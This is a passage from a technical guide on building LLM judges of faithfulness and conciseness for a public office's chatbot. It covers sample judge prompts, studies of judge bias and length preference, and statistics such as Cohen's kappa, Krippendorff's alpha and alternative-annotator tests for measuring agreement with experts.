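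A passage taken alone can also support a claim that another part of the source defeats. *The Warrant Gap* has a separate label for such cases. Suppose a sentence further down the office's page exempts people who move within the same building. The claim "Everyone who moves must report it" would match the opening sentence quite well but still be wrong. The judge therefore has to read the whole source before it accepts a claim.

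Some claims can be verified only by combining several passages. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an answer states that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. One sentence of the source limits the extension to the free-trial plan, the next limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a later one gives the seven days. Their system first checks the claim against two neighbouring sentences at a time. No pair contains all three details, so the system labels the claim "not found". A second check against the full source corrects the verdict. A prompt that allows only one quotation per claim could cause the same error.

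A "not found" verdict has no source passage to quote, so a reviewer who doubts it has to search the source. These verdicts therefore take the most time to check, and they probably include many of the false flags on reworded claims.

### Setting aside what the model knows

Some of what a language model learned in training will conflict with the source. If an office changed its deadline from 21 days to 28 last month, a judge that relies on its training could reject the correct answer and accept the old one. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a test that keeps the source separate from what the model learned. A claim c passes if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to the given doc, c is true".

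*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges mark answers by the reference they are given, whether or not it is true. The researchers took questions with reference answers from four datasets and replaced each reference with a wrong one, either a random name or number of the same type or a plausible mistake. For a question about the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup, they changed the reference from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who was not a footballer, or to Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. They then wrote one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement, and had the judge mark each.

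The next table shows results for random replacements on one of the datasets, NQ-Open, which consists of general-knowledge questions.

| Judge | Accepts a matching answer, original reference | Accepts a matching answer, replaced reference | Accepts the true answer against the replaced reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 26.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 50.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.3, 70B | 99.4% | 54.3% | 25.9% |
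| Qwen-3, 30B, reasoning version | 99.4% | 98.2% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 98.7% | 7.4% |

An ideal judge would score 100%, 100% and 0%. GPT-4o rejected nearly three-quarters of the answers that agreed with the replaced reference, even though the task was little more than comparing two names. It did better when the replacement was plausible, accepting 71.2% of the answers that matched.

A further test suggests that the model's own knowledge causes the loss of accuracy. Where a judge disagreed with the original reference, the researchers replaced the reference with the judge's own answer. The loss nearly disappeared, so the judges could follow the procedure when the reference didn't conflict with their own answers. The loss was also larger for long-standing facts than for facts that change quickly.

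Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models do not overcome this fundamental limitation, but their GPT-5 results suggest a milder one. GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and most of its remaining errors on NQ-Open came from accepting true answers that the reference contradicted, which would be misses for a faithfulness judge.

An explicit instruction reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Telling GPT-4o in the prompt that the reference might differ from its own knowledge, and that only the reference counted, cut the loss of accuracy on the random replacements from 37.3 to 22.5 points. The experiment used short factual answers and deliberately odd references, so a judge reading a full policy document may behave differently. The office could easily run its own version by changing 28 days to 35 in a copy of the source, writing an answer that says five weeks,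 and checking that the judge accepts that answer and rejects "28 days".

### Answers that say almost nothing

Both rules score only what an answer contains. If the user asks about the deadline and the penalty, and the chatbot replies "You must report a change of address", the reply scores 100% because it makes one claim and the source supports it. Answer D, which covers both questions, scores 80%. Tuning a chatbot to raise this score may therefore make it say very little.

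Measuring coverage, the share of relevant facts that an answer states correctly, requires a full list of those facts, which is why Santillana chose motor racing. The timing data yield a definite set of facts for each decision, such as when a driver stopped and which tyres the team fitted. Santillana could therefore measure coverage as well as the more usual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the data support. The F1 score combines precision and coverage and is low if either is low.

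| Model and language | Precision | Coverage | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3, Portuguese | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5, Portuguese | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Portuguese | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Grok 4.3, English | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 |

In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 was the most precise of the six models but came last on the score that combined precision with coverage. This is the paper's headline case and its most extreme. Grok led on precision by only 0.001, and in English and Spanish the most precise model came second on the combined score. Still, the ranking changed in every language, and a milder version of the effect appeared with weather forecasts. Asking for completeness in the prompt didn't solve the problem. When Santillana told five models to state every fact the data supported, average coverage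 in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

A faithfulness judge therefore also needs a completeness check. The office's experts could list what each type of question requires, here the deadline and the possible penalty, and a second prompt could check whether the answer covers each item. Zhang tested a similar method, in which the judge split the reference answer into pieces and looked for each one in the answer under test. On a dataset where half of the answers left out part of the reference, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 95% of the incomplete answers this way, against 55.5% when it split the answer under test instead. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 87% and 16%.

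The completeness check can be too strict if the reference contains more than the user needs. It accepted only 16% to 38% of the full-length answers that models had written freely, although nobody had verified that these were complete. A list of required points is a safer reference than a long model answer. Separate prompts for the two checks also seem better. When Zhang asked for both checks in one reply, the judges found fewer of the incomplete answers than when they checked only completeness.

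### A prompt to start from

This prompt asks for claim-by-claim verdicts in a single call. The words in braces stand for text that the program inserts.

```
You will receive a source, a question and an answer. Check whether
the source supports each factual claim in the answer. Treat the
source as correct even if you believe it is wrong or out of date.
Do not use any other knowledge of the subject.

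1. List every factual claim in the answer. Word each claim so that
   it makes sense alone. Keep all conditions, negations, numbers and
   dates, and words such as "may", "must" and "up to". List a
   repeated claim once. Skip greetings and offers of help.

2. For each claim, read the whole source. Copy word for word every
   passage that bears on the claim, including any exception.

3. Give each claim one label:
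   SUPPORTED: according to the source, the claim is true. Different
   wording is fine if the meaning is the same.
   CONTRADICTED: according to the source, the claim is false.
   NOT_FOUND: the source does not settle the matter.

4. Return a JSON list. Each item has the fields "claim",
   "passages", "reason" (one sentence) and "label".

Source: {source}
Question: {question}
Answer: {answer}
```

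The prompt doesn't ask for an overall verdict, because ordinary code can apply the strict rule without error. The code should also check that every quoted passage occurs in the source, and put answers with no factual claims, such as refusals, in a separate category, since their ratio would be zero divided by zero. If a reply is missing or unreadable, the code should record a failure and try again. In Santillana's runs, failed extractions silently counted as zero and for a time reversed the ranking of two models.

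If the listed claims are closer to the source than to the answer, a separate call that is given only the answer should list them instead. The office should add its own rules on units, rounding and synonyms under SUPPORTED, and can later add examples that its experts have labelled.

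## Building a judge of conciseness

A judge of faithfulness compares an answer with a fixed text, but a judge of conciseness has no such text because what is superfluous depends on what the reader needs. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) compares the style of mathematical proofs written by language models and points out that an expert may prefer the most compressed proof and fill in the missing steps, while a novice needs to see them.

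The public office therefore has to decide who its reader is before it writes a rubric. Its chatbot answers members of the public who have a particular question and don't know the regulations. Answers written for an adviser who handles such cases every week would need a different rubric.

### Questions that a judge can check

If the rubric's only question is "Is this answer concise?", experts and judges have to guess what the reader needs. Narrower questions leave less to guess. The table applies four of them to answer C, which is 69 words long.

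| Question | Found in answer C | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Does it state anything twice? | "which means that you have a period of 28 days in which to report it"; "in other words if you do not report the change within the 28 days" | 29 |
| Does it give facts that the user neither asked for nor needs? | Nothing | 0 |
| Does it contain padding, such as thanks or a restatement of the question? | "Thank you for your question about reporting a change of address." | 11 |
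| Can other words go without changing the meaning? | "and that penalty may be" | 5 |

Deleting these 45 words leaves "You must report a change of address within 28 days. If your report is late, this may lead to a penalty, up to £50." The shorter version keeps both facts and the qualifiers "may" and "up to".

Almost any answer can lose a word or two, so the rubric needs some tolerance. Answer A could have "if late" instead of "if you are late", but no reader would notice the difference. The office could start by failing answers in which at least a fifth of the words can be cut, then adjust that limit to match its experts' verdicts.

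Unrequested content is the hardest of the four to settle. Suppose the website did mention an online form, and the chatbot ended its answer with "You can report the move online." The user didn't ask about this, but she will probably need it next. The office should list the extras it allows, such as the next step and any notice the law requires, and treat other unrequested facts as superfluous.

A judge should not grade conciseness by length alone. Under the rubric in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), a long response full of useful content is not verbose. To catch answers that are too short, a judge prompt in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) has the judge decide whether a response uses more words than needed, fewer, or about the right number. The office could instead run its completeness check first and grade only complete answers for conciseness.

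### A verdict on one answer

The simplest judge reads one answer and grades it. Ghafari and colleagues tested a basic version by giving a GPT model a short definition of conciseness and an answer, and asking for a score from 0 to 10. The scores had no significant correlation with human ratings (−0.108). But the prompt left out the question, which the human raters had, so the result is stronger evidence against that prompt than against judges that grade one answer at a time.

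A judge may also read a numerical scale backwards. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* quotes a small model's explanation of its own ratings on a scale where 4 meant very concise and 0 meant overly long. According to that explanation, the model had given high scores to verbose answers and low scores to concise ones. A model's explanation of its mistakes may be wrong, but plain labels such as "concise" and "not concise" avoid the problem.

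The following prompt has the judge find the superfluous words and leaves the verdict to ordinary code.

```
You will receive a question, a list of points the answer must cover,
a list of permitted extras, and an answer. The reader is a member of
the public who does not know the regulations. Find the words that
this reader could do without. Do not judge whether the answer is true.

1. Copy word for word every stretch of the answer that could go
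   without loss to the reader. Keep all required points, permitted
   extras and conditions, and words such as "may" and "up to".
   If the answer states something twice, copy only one of the two
   statements.

2. Give each stretch one label:
   REPEATED: the answer states this elsewhere.
   UNREQUESTED: a fact that is on neither list.
   PADDING: thanks, announcements, or the question restated.
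   WORDY: the sentence means the same without these words.

3. Return a JSON list. Each item has the fields "words", "label" and
   "reason" (one sentence). If nothing can go, return an empty list.

Question: {question}
Required points: {points}
Permitted extras: {extras}
Answer: {answer}
```

The code checks that each stretch occurs in the answer, counts the words and applies the limit. It can also delete the stretches, so a reviewer can read what remains and see whether the judge cut too much. The office has to check the shortened text for faithfulness again before publishing it, although a faithfulness judge may wrongly reject a condensed answer.

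### Choosing between two answers

A judge can also compare two answers to the same question and pick the more concise one, so nobody has to decide how many words are too many. Petrov and colleagues found that comparing proofs worked better than scoring them for two other qualities, how little calculation a proof needs and how easy it is to follow. Their judge matched human preferences 82% and 85% of the time, respectively, when it compared two proofs, but only about 66% of the time when it scored each proof from 0 to 10.

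But the better of two answers may still be far too long, so comparison is more useful for choosing between two versions of a chatbot than for approving individual answers. The answers also have to be equally faithful and complete, or the shorter one may win because it leaves something out.

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built this condition into ContextualJudgeBench, their set of 2,000 answer pairs. The judge applies four criteria in a fixed order:

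1. If one answer declines to reply, is it right to do so?
2. If both answers reply, which is more faithful to the source?
3. If they are equally faithful, which is more complete?
4. If they are equally complete, which is more concise?

Each judge compares the answers in every pair twice, once in each order, and gets credit only if it chooses correctly both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The table gives results for five judges, with separate columns for question answering (QA) and summaries.

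| Judge | Faithfulness, QA | Faithfulness, summaries | Completeness, QA | Completeness, summaries | Conciseness, QA | Conciseness, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 84.4% | 59.2% | 48.4% | 63.7% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.0% | 50.4% | 41.2% | 60.6% | 20.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 50.8% | 39.6% | 56.2% | 12.9% | 22.5% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 60.8% | 54.8% | 40.8% | 53.4% | 44.7% | 36.1% |
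| OffsetBias-8B | 34.0% | 26.4% | 33.2% | 21.1% | 46.3% | 23.0% |

The best judge overall, o1, did worse than guessing on conciseness in question answering. Xu and colleagues suggest this is partly due to length bias, a tendency to prefer longer answers. The lengths are consistent with this. The concise answer averaged 116 tokens (words or parts of words) and the other 281 in the question-answering pairs, compared with 77 and 118 in the summary pairs, where o1 did better. OffsetBias-8B, a small judge trained on data designed to reduce such biases, was weak on most criteria but did best on the question-answering pairs.

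A judge can score below 25% for reasons other than length bias. One that always picks the first answer shown scores zero, even if it has no length bias. The researchers also made some of the longer answers by having a model insert quotations from the source, which a judge might reasonably treat as useful evidence.

Judges also sometimes made the correct choice using the wrong criterion. The researchers had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct choices. Counting only choices made for the right reason lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, and the reasons were often wrong for completeness and conciseness. Naming only the relevant criterion in the prompt helped somewhat with conciseness. Panels of judges rarely did better than their best member.

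Much stronger models have since replaced all five judges, so the scores don't show how well a current model would do. But they do show that a judge can be good at faithfulness and poor at conciseness, so a team has to test the two separately. Specialised training may also help. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) trained judges for answers based on retrieved sources and reported significant improvements on both faithfulness and conciseness. Calibration for conciseness was still under way in August 2026, when Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* updated a medical records benchmark mainly to calibrate its judges of conciseness, completeness and accuracy.

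### Length bias differs between judges

Not every judge prefers longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 50 pairs, each made up of an answer and a version that a model had expanded without adding facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one, so a positive score means a preference for length. As a check, Soumik also made 25 pairs in which the longer answer was better, by cutting full answers to about 40% of their length.

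| Judge | Bias, simple prompt | Bias, step-by-step prompt | Preferred the full answer to the cut one, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

With the simple prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the longer answers, GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude leaned towards the shorter ones. All five recognised most of the full answers. Asking for step-by-step analysis shifted GPT-4o's and Claude's preferences towards longer answers.

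These figures are rough, so the variation between models is more informative than any single score. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposedly expanded version was shorter than the original, so the longer version was not always the padded one. Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, on models that are no longer current.

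High ratings for long answers don't prove bias, because long answers may be better. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) found that LLM judges gave higher ratings to longer answers, but the relationship practically disappeared once the researchers took human ratings into account.

The office could test its own judge more directly by taking 50 answers that its experts consider concise, adding repetition and padding but no facts, and having the judge compare each original with its padded version in both orders. The judge should prefer the original almost every time. The test should also include answers with a required point removed, to catch a judge that always picks the shorter text.

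### Measuring how far an answer will shrink

Instead of asking a model for an opinion, a team can have it shorten the answer and count the words that remain. ConCISE, the method of Ghafari and colleagues, works as follows:

1. A language model receives the question and the answer and writes three shorter versions: a summary in new words, a selection of the most relevant sentences, and a copy with all non-essential words deleted.
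2. A language model checks whether each version keeps the meaning and every name, date and place.
3. A program counts the words and calculates the score.

The published formula is:

```
ConCISE = 1/3 × [ (1 − (|A| − |AS|) / |A|)
                + (1 − (|A| − |ES|) / |A|)
                + (1 − (|A| − |RW|) / |A|) ]
```

|A| is the number of words in the answer. The other three terms refer to the summary in new words (AS), the selected sentences (ES) and the copy with words removed (RW). If they are the lengths of these shortened versions, each bracket is the share of words kept. The formula then simplifies to (|AS| + |ES| + |RW|) / (3 × |A|), and a higher score means a more concise answer.

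The paper's text instead defines the three terms as differences in length between the answer and each version. Under that definition, the formula would give the share of words removed, so verbose answers would score higher. But the reported results fit the share of words kept, because the scores rose with human ratings on a scale where 5 meant very concise.

For answer C, a model might write a summary of 18 words, select the second and third sentences (58 words) and prune the answer to the 24 words given above. The score would be (18 + 58 + 24) / (3 × 69), or 0.48. For answer A, versions of 14, 22 and 20 words would give 0.85.

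To validate the method, the researchers took answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write a padded version of each answer. Three people rated the answers and compared them in pairs. ConCISE's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.47 to 0.63, depending on which model did the shortening. In the comparisons, ConCISE agreed with people 90% to 94% of the time, while a GPT model asked to pick the more concise answer agreed only 39% of the time.

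This is encouraging, but the test was probably easy. The researchers had told GPT-4o to make the padded answers notably longer, so a word count might have done nearly as well in the comparisons, but the paper doesn't report that baseline.

The method also has gaps. The incomplete reply "28 days" would score close to 1, because there is almost nothing to remove. Selecting whole sentences cannot remove repetition within a sentence, so the version of answer C shortened this way kept 58 of its 69 words. The check in the second step requires the shortened versions to keep every name and date, even those in facts the user didn't ask for. The paper doesn't explain what happens to the score when a version fails the check.

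Petrov and colleagues use a simpler measure, the length of the original divided by the length of a single shortened version. With the pruned versions, the ratio is 2.9 for answer C and 1.1 for answer A. They treat two proofs as equally concise if their ratios differ by 10% or less. Their preferred model preserved the argument in 94% of its shortened proofs and another model did so in 88%, so a team has to check the shortened texts before trusting the ratio.

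They also tested length alone, and choosing the shorter proof matched human judgements of conciseness 42% of the time, compared with 60% for the ratio. A proof may be long because its method needs many steps, and an answer about a regulation may be long because the regulation is complicated.

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, object that ConCISE measures an answer against itself rather than against what the question requires. For each of the 304 simple prompts in their benchmark, YapBench, they wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond that answer, with a minimum of zero. For "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", the reference answer is "Jupiter". Of the 76 models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, wrote the least excess text, about 23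 characters on their combined index, compared with 87 for the newer GPT-5.2.

The office could write such answers for its most common questions. Here, "Within 28 days. A late report may lead to a penalty of up to £50" would be enough. Answer A is 7 words longer than this, and answer C is 54 words longer. This measure catches unrequested facts, which ConCISE can miss. However, it gives a perfect score to any answer shorter than the reference, even a wrong one, so faithfulness and completeness must also be checked. It is harder to use for questions with no obvious shortest answer. Borisov and colleagues revised or removed prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about what was sufficient.

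### Why human labels for conciseness are weak

All these designs must be tested against human labels, which often have poor reliability statistics for conciseness. In *Play Favorites*, three trained raters graded 5,364 answers. All three gave the same conciseness rating 88% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.15. When more experienced annotators graded a subset, 95% of the original ratings fell within the range of the new ratings, yet the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.12.

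Spiliopoulou and colleagues attribute such contrasts partly to skewed labels. Suppose two experts each mark 8 of 100 answers as not concise, but have only 2 of these answers in common. They agree on 88 answers, mostly because both pass nearly everything, but they disagree about most of the answers that either one marked, which are the kind the judge is supposed to find. Cohen's kappa is about 0.18.

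The question put to raters also matters. Raters in *Play Favorites* judged how focused each answer was on the input, from "not at all" to "completely", which measures relevance. Most of answer C is relevant to the user's question, so it could get a high mark for conciseness despite its repetition.

Annotators can still disagree about conciseness when good and bad answers are better balanced. Petrov and colleagues had people choose the more concise of two proofs, so a shortage of verbose answers did not cause the disagreement. Agreement was 58%, counting half a point when one person had no preference, while random choices would score 50% or slightly more. Agreement on the other four qualities was above 80%. The annotators explained that proofs were verbose in different ways, and that their choices depended on which redundant parts they focused on.

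When the office's experts mark unnecessary words, they should therefore note which of the four questions above applies before passing or failing the answer. If one expert overlooked a repetition, seeing the other's marks will probably settle the disagreement. If they disagree about whether the reader needs a fact, the office has to add a rule to its list of permitted extras. The office should also include enough verbose answers in the golden set, adding padded copies of real answers if necessary. It should report results for those copies separately because artificial padding may be easier to spot.

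## Measuring how well a judge agrees with the experts

With a judge and a set of expert labels in hand, the office can run the judge on the test part of its golden set and compare the verdicts. Suppose that the test part has 200 answers and that the results for faithfulness look like this:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: unfaithful | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Experts: faithful | 24 | 136 | 160 |
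| Total | 56 | 144 | 200 |

The simplest measures come straight from the table, and the same arithmetic works for conciseness.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (32 + 136) / 200 | 84% |
| False-flag rate | 24 / 160 | 15% |
| Miss rate | 8 / 40 | 20% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 32 / 56 | 57% |

### What each figure hides

Raw agreement of 84% sounds good, but a program that passed every answer without reading it would score 80% on this set. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how often the judge and the experts would agree by chance. The experts call 80% of the answers faithful and the judge passes 72%. If the judge handed out its verdicts at random in those proportions, both would pass an answer 0.80 × 0.72 = 57.6% of the time and both would reject it 0.20 × 0.28 = 5.6% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 63.2%, and kappa is the share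 of the remaining distance that the judge covers:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
      = (0.840 − 0.632) / (1 − 0.632)
      = 0.57
```

The program that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. Raw agreement can also be well above kappa in real studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, cites one in which raw agreement was 0.80 but kappa was only 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the others.

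Kappa doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes. A second judge might catch only 21 of the 40 unfaithful answers but falsely flag just 5 of the 160 faithful ones. Its kappa would also be 0.57, and its raw agreement would be higher, at 88%. But it would miss 19 unfaithful answers, while the first judge misses 8. If the office worries mostly about misleading the public, it should prefer the first judge, even though that judge's kappa is no higher and its raw agreement is lower.

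Balanced accuracy has the same weakness, because it averages the results for faithful and unfaithful answers. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a smaller model built for fact-checking. On the ExpertQA dataset, their balanced accuracies were 60.8% and 60.0%, but their errors differed. GPT-4 Turbo missed 47% of the unsupported claims and falsely flagged 32% of the supported ones, while the smaller model missed 33% and falsely flagged 47%. On 5 of the study's 14 datasets, the two models agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged.

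Unlike the false-flag rate, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common unfaithful answers are. A judge with a false-flag rate of 15% passes 85% of faithful answers. But there are four times as many faithful answers as unfaithful ones, so the judge raises 24 false flags and 32 correct ones. The employee who reads the flagged answers will find nothing wrong with 43% of them and may conclude that the judge is worse than it is.

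All these figures are estimates from a sample. The judge caught 32 of 40 unfaithful answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 90%, so the true miss rate could be from 10% to 35%. The interval for the false-flag rate is narrower, about 10% to 21%, because it is based on 160 answers. If a new prompt catches 34 of the 40 instead of 32, the office has no good reason to think the prompt is better.

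### Kappa depends on the share of unfaithful answers

A judge can have the same error rates on two sets of answers but very different kappas. In the next table, the false-flag rate stays at 15% and the miss rate at 20%, and only the share of unfaithful answers changes.

| Share of answers that are unfaithful | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.5% | 0.65 | 84% |
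| 20% | 84.0% | 0.57 | 57% |
| 10% | 84.5% | 0.43 | 37% |
| 5% | 84.8% | 0.29 | 22% |

When unfaithful answers are rare, raw agreement hardly changes, but kappa falls by more than half because chance agreement is high. False flags also outnumber correct ones. If an office fills half of its test set with suspected errors and then runs the judge on live answers, of which 5% are unfaithful, nearly four in five flags will be false, even though the judge hasn't got worse.

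Many papers describe kappa using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". This judge's agreement with the experts is substantial in the first row, moderate in the next two and "fair" in the last. These labels are of little use unless the share of unfaithful answers is also reported, and kappas from sets with different shares aren't comparable. The false-flag and miss rates carry over better to a new set, provided that its answers are about as hard to judge.

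### When to use alpha or a rank correlation

Kappa compares two raters who have both labelled every item. In golden sets, though, several experts often each label only part of the set, or score items from 1 to 5 instead of pass or fail. Krippendorff's alpha handles several raters, missing labels and ordered categories, and can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

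In the 200-answer table, the judge and the experts disagree on 32 answers, or 16%. Their 400 combined verdicts include 96 "unfaithful" and 304 "faithful", so two verdicts drawn at random from them would differ 36.6% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.16/0.366 = 0.56, almost the same as kappa. With two raters and complete pass/fail labels, there is no reason to prefer alpha to kappa.

A rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of answers matches the experts'. It suits a judge whose scores are used only to order answers, for example to decide which ones a reviewer should read first. It is the wrong measure when an answer needs a fixed score to be released. If a judge marks every answer one point lower than the experts do, the rank correlation is perfect, but with a pass mark of 4 the judge would reject every answer the experts scored 4.

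Correlation is also an unreliable way to check whether a judge ranks chatbots correctly, because there are usually too few chatbots to compare. Each dataset that Godbole and Jia examined had answers from at most six systems, which Godbole and Jia consider too few for a reliable correlation.

### Comparing the judge with another expert

Experts also disagree with each other, so a judge's kappa of 0.57 is hard to interpret until the office knows how well its experts agree. If two experts reach a kappa of 0.60 on the same answers, the judge agrees with them nearly as well as they agree with each other, but if they reach 0.85, its agreement is much lower than theirs.

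*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 54 models. Three people and every model marked the same 1,994 answers as right, partly right or wrong by comparing each with a reference answer. The paper first filtered the models by their correlation with the average human score, and 36 reached the required 0.80. It then compared each model's average kappa with the three people to the people's average kappa with each other, which was 0.80, and expressed the difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from the human average. The top tier had 27 models, of which 23 were called human-like because they were within one standard deviation and four "super-consistent" because they were further above. GPT-4o passed the filter with a correlation of 0.82 but missed the top tier because its kappa was 0.73.

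The count of 27 depends on the cutoff. It would be 18 with a cutoff of half a standard deviation and 29 with one and a half. The z-scores are also hard to follow. GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.792, below the human average of 0.801, but a positive z-score of 0.41. The paper explains that the human average shifts when the model is in the group, but its formula includes only pairs of humans and would give a negative score. The plain kappas are easier to interpret. They also make the "super-consistent" models look less remarkable, since the best reached 0.813, close to the human average. The results are also limited evidence about faithfulness, because the task was to compare answers with a reference answer, not a source document.

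### The alternative annotator test

A kappa close to the experts' own still leaves the office to decide how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that ends in a yes or a no. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that all of them have labelled. For pass/fail labels it works like this:

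1. Set one expert aside. For each answer, calculate the share of the remaining experts who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the expert set aside.
2. Count how often the judge does at least as well as that expert, and how often the expert does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the expert's figure, because a judge is cheaper than a person. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. Then use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than what remains.
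4. Repeat this for every expert and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Suppose the office tries this with three experts and 100 answers. In the first round, the judge and the expert set aside tie on 80 answers, the expert does better on 12 and the judge does better on 8. Counting ties for both, the judge does at least as well as the expert on 88% of the answers, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 92%. Subtracting the 20-point allowance lowers the expert's figure to 72%, which gives the judge a lead of 16 points. That lead is more than three times its standard error, so the judge wins the round despite being slightly worse than the expert.

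Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed with some prompt on nine of them. They also prove that a judge that always gives the majority verdict does at least as well as every annotator on every item. This may explain the "super-consistent" models above, since a judge that usually gives the majority verdict can agree with each person more than people agree with each other.

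The test has a serious weakness for faithfulness because unfaithful answers are usually rare. Suppose that three experts agree on all 100 answers and find 10 of them unfaithful. A program that labels every answer faithful does as well as each expert on 90 answers, and each expert does as well as the program on all 100. The gap of 10 points is well inside the allowance of 20, and the result is statistically significant, so the program passes the test even though it catches none of the unfaithful answers.

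Something similar happened in SummEval, one of the ten datasets, where experts had rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They gave a 5 for factual consistency in 89% of cases. Mistral-v3, a small model that also gave mostly 5s, did at least as well as the experts on this quality 87% of the time. The other models, which gave a 5 only about 30% of the time, did so about 45% of the time. Yet Mistral's scores across all four qualities had a correlation of just 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rarer labels more weight when labels are this skewed, and the office should do so.

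*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that avoids much of this problem and doesn't require the same experts to label every answer. The test draws three expert labels for each answer and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three with the judge's verdict and recalculates alpha. It repeats this on many random resamples of the answers. The judge passes if alpha falls by no more than a tenth of the experts' disagreement in at least 95% of the resamples. If the experts' alpha is 0.75, their disagreement is 0.25 and the permitted fall is 0.025.

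The program that passes every answer would fail by this measure. In the example with 10 unfaithful answers, replacing one expert's verdicts with the program's would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.47.

The newer test is also harder for real models. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 95. One dataset, of photographs, had known true labels, so the researchers could use it to check the test itself. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

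About 100 items were often enough, but pass/fail labels need more than labels with several categories. The experts must also agree reasonably well, because the permitted fall grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the experts' alpha was below 0.1. The researchers advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2, which would rule out the conciseness ratings in *Play Favorites*, where alpha was 0.15.

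A judge that passes either test could stand in for one more annotator. Neither test measures how many unfaithful answers will reach the public, so the office has to read the result alongside the miss rate.

### The reference standard changes the result

"Agreement with the experts" can mean agreement with any one of them, with the majority, or with a label they settled on after discussion. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, the same judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority 51% of the time.

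Agreement with at least one expert is a very easy standard for pass/fail verdicts, because any verdict matches someone when the experts are split. The more often the experts disagree, the higher the judge tends to score. Suppose three experts agree on 70 of 100 answers and split on the other 30. If the judge matches them on 60 of the 70 and sides with the majority on 12 of the 30, it agrees with the majority on 72% of the answers and with at least one expert on 90%.

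The office should use the settled label for its main table, since that label is the best estimate of the right verdict. To compare the judge with a human expert, it should calculate the judge's kappa with each expert's first-round labels and compare the average with the experts' kappas with each other. An expert's agreement with the settled label would be too high a benchmark because she helped to settle it.

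Published averages are a poor substitute for these comparisons. In the healthcare review, the median agreement rate was 0.83 over 13 studies, the median kappa 0.78 over 10 and the median correlation 0.69 over 13. These medians come largely from different studies of different tasks, so they don't show that judges do better on agreement than on correlation. The choice of test items can matter more than the choice of measure. In one of the studies, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts.

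### Telling noise from disagreement

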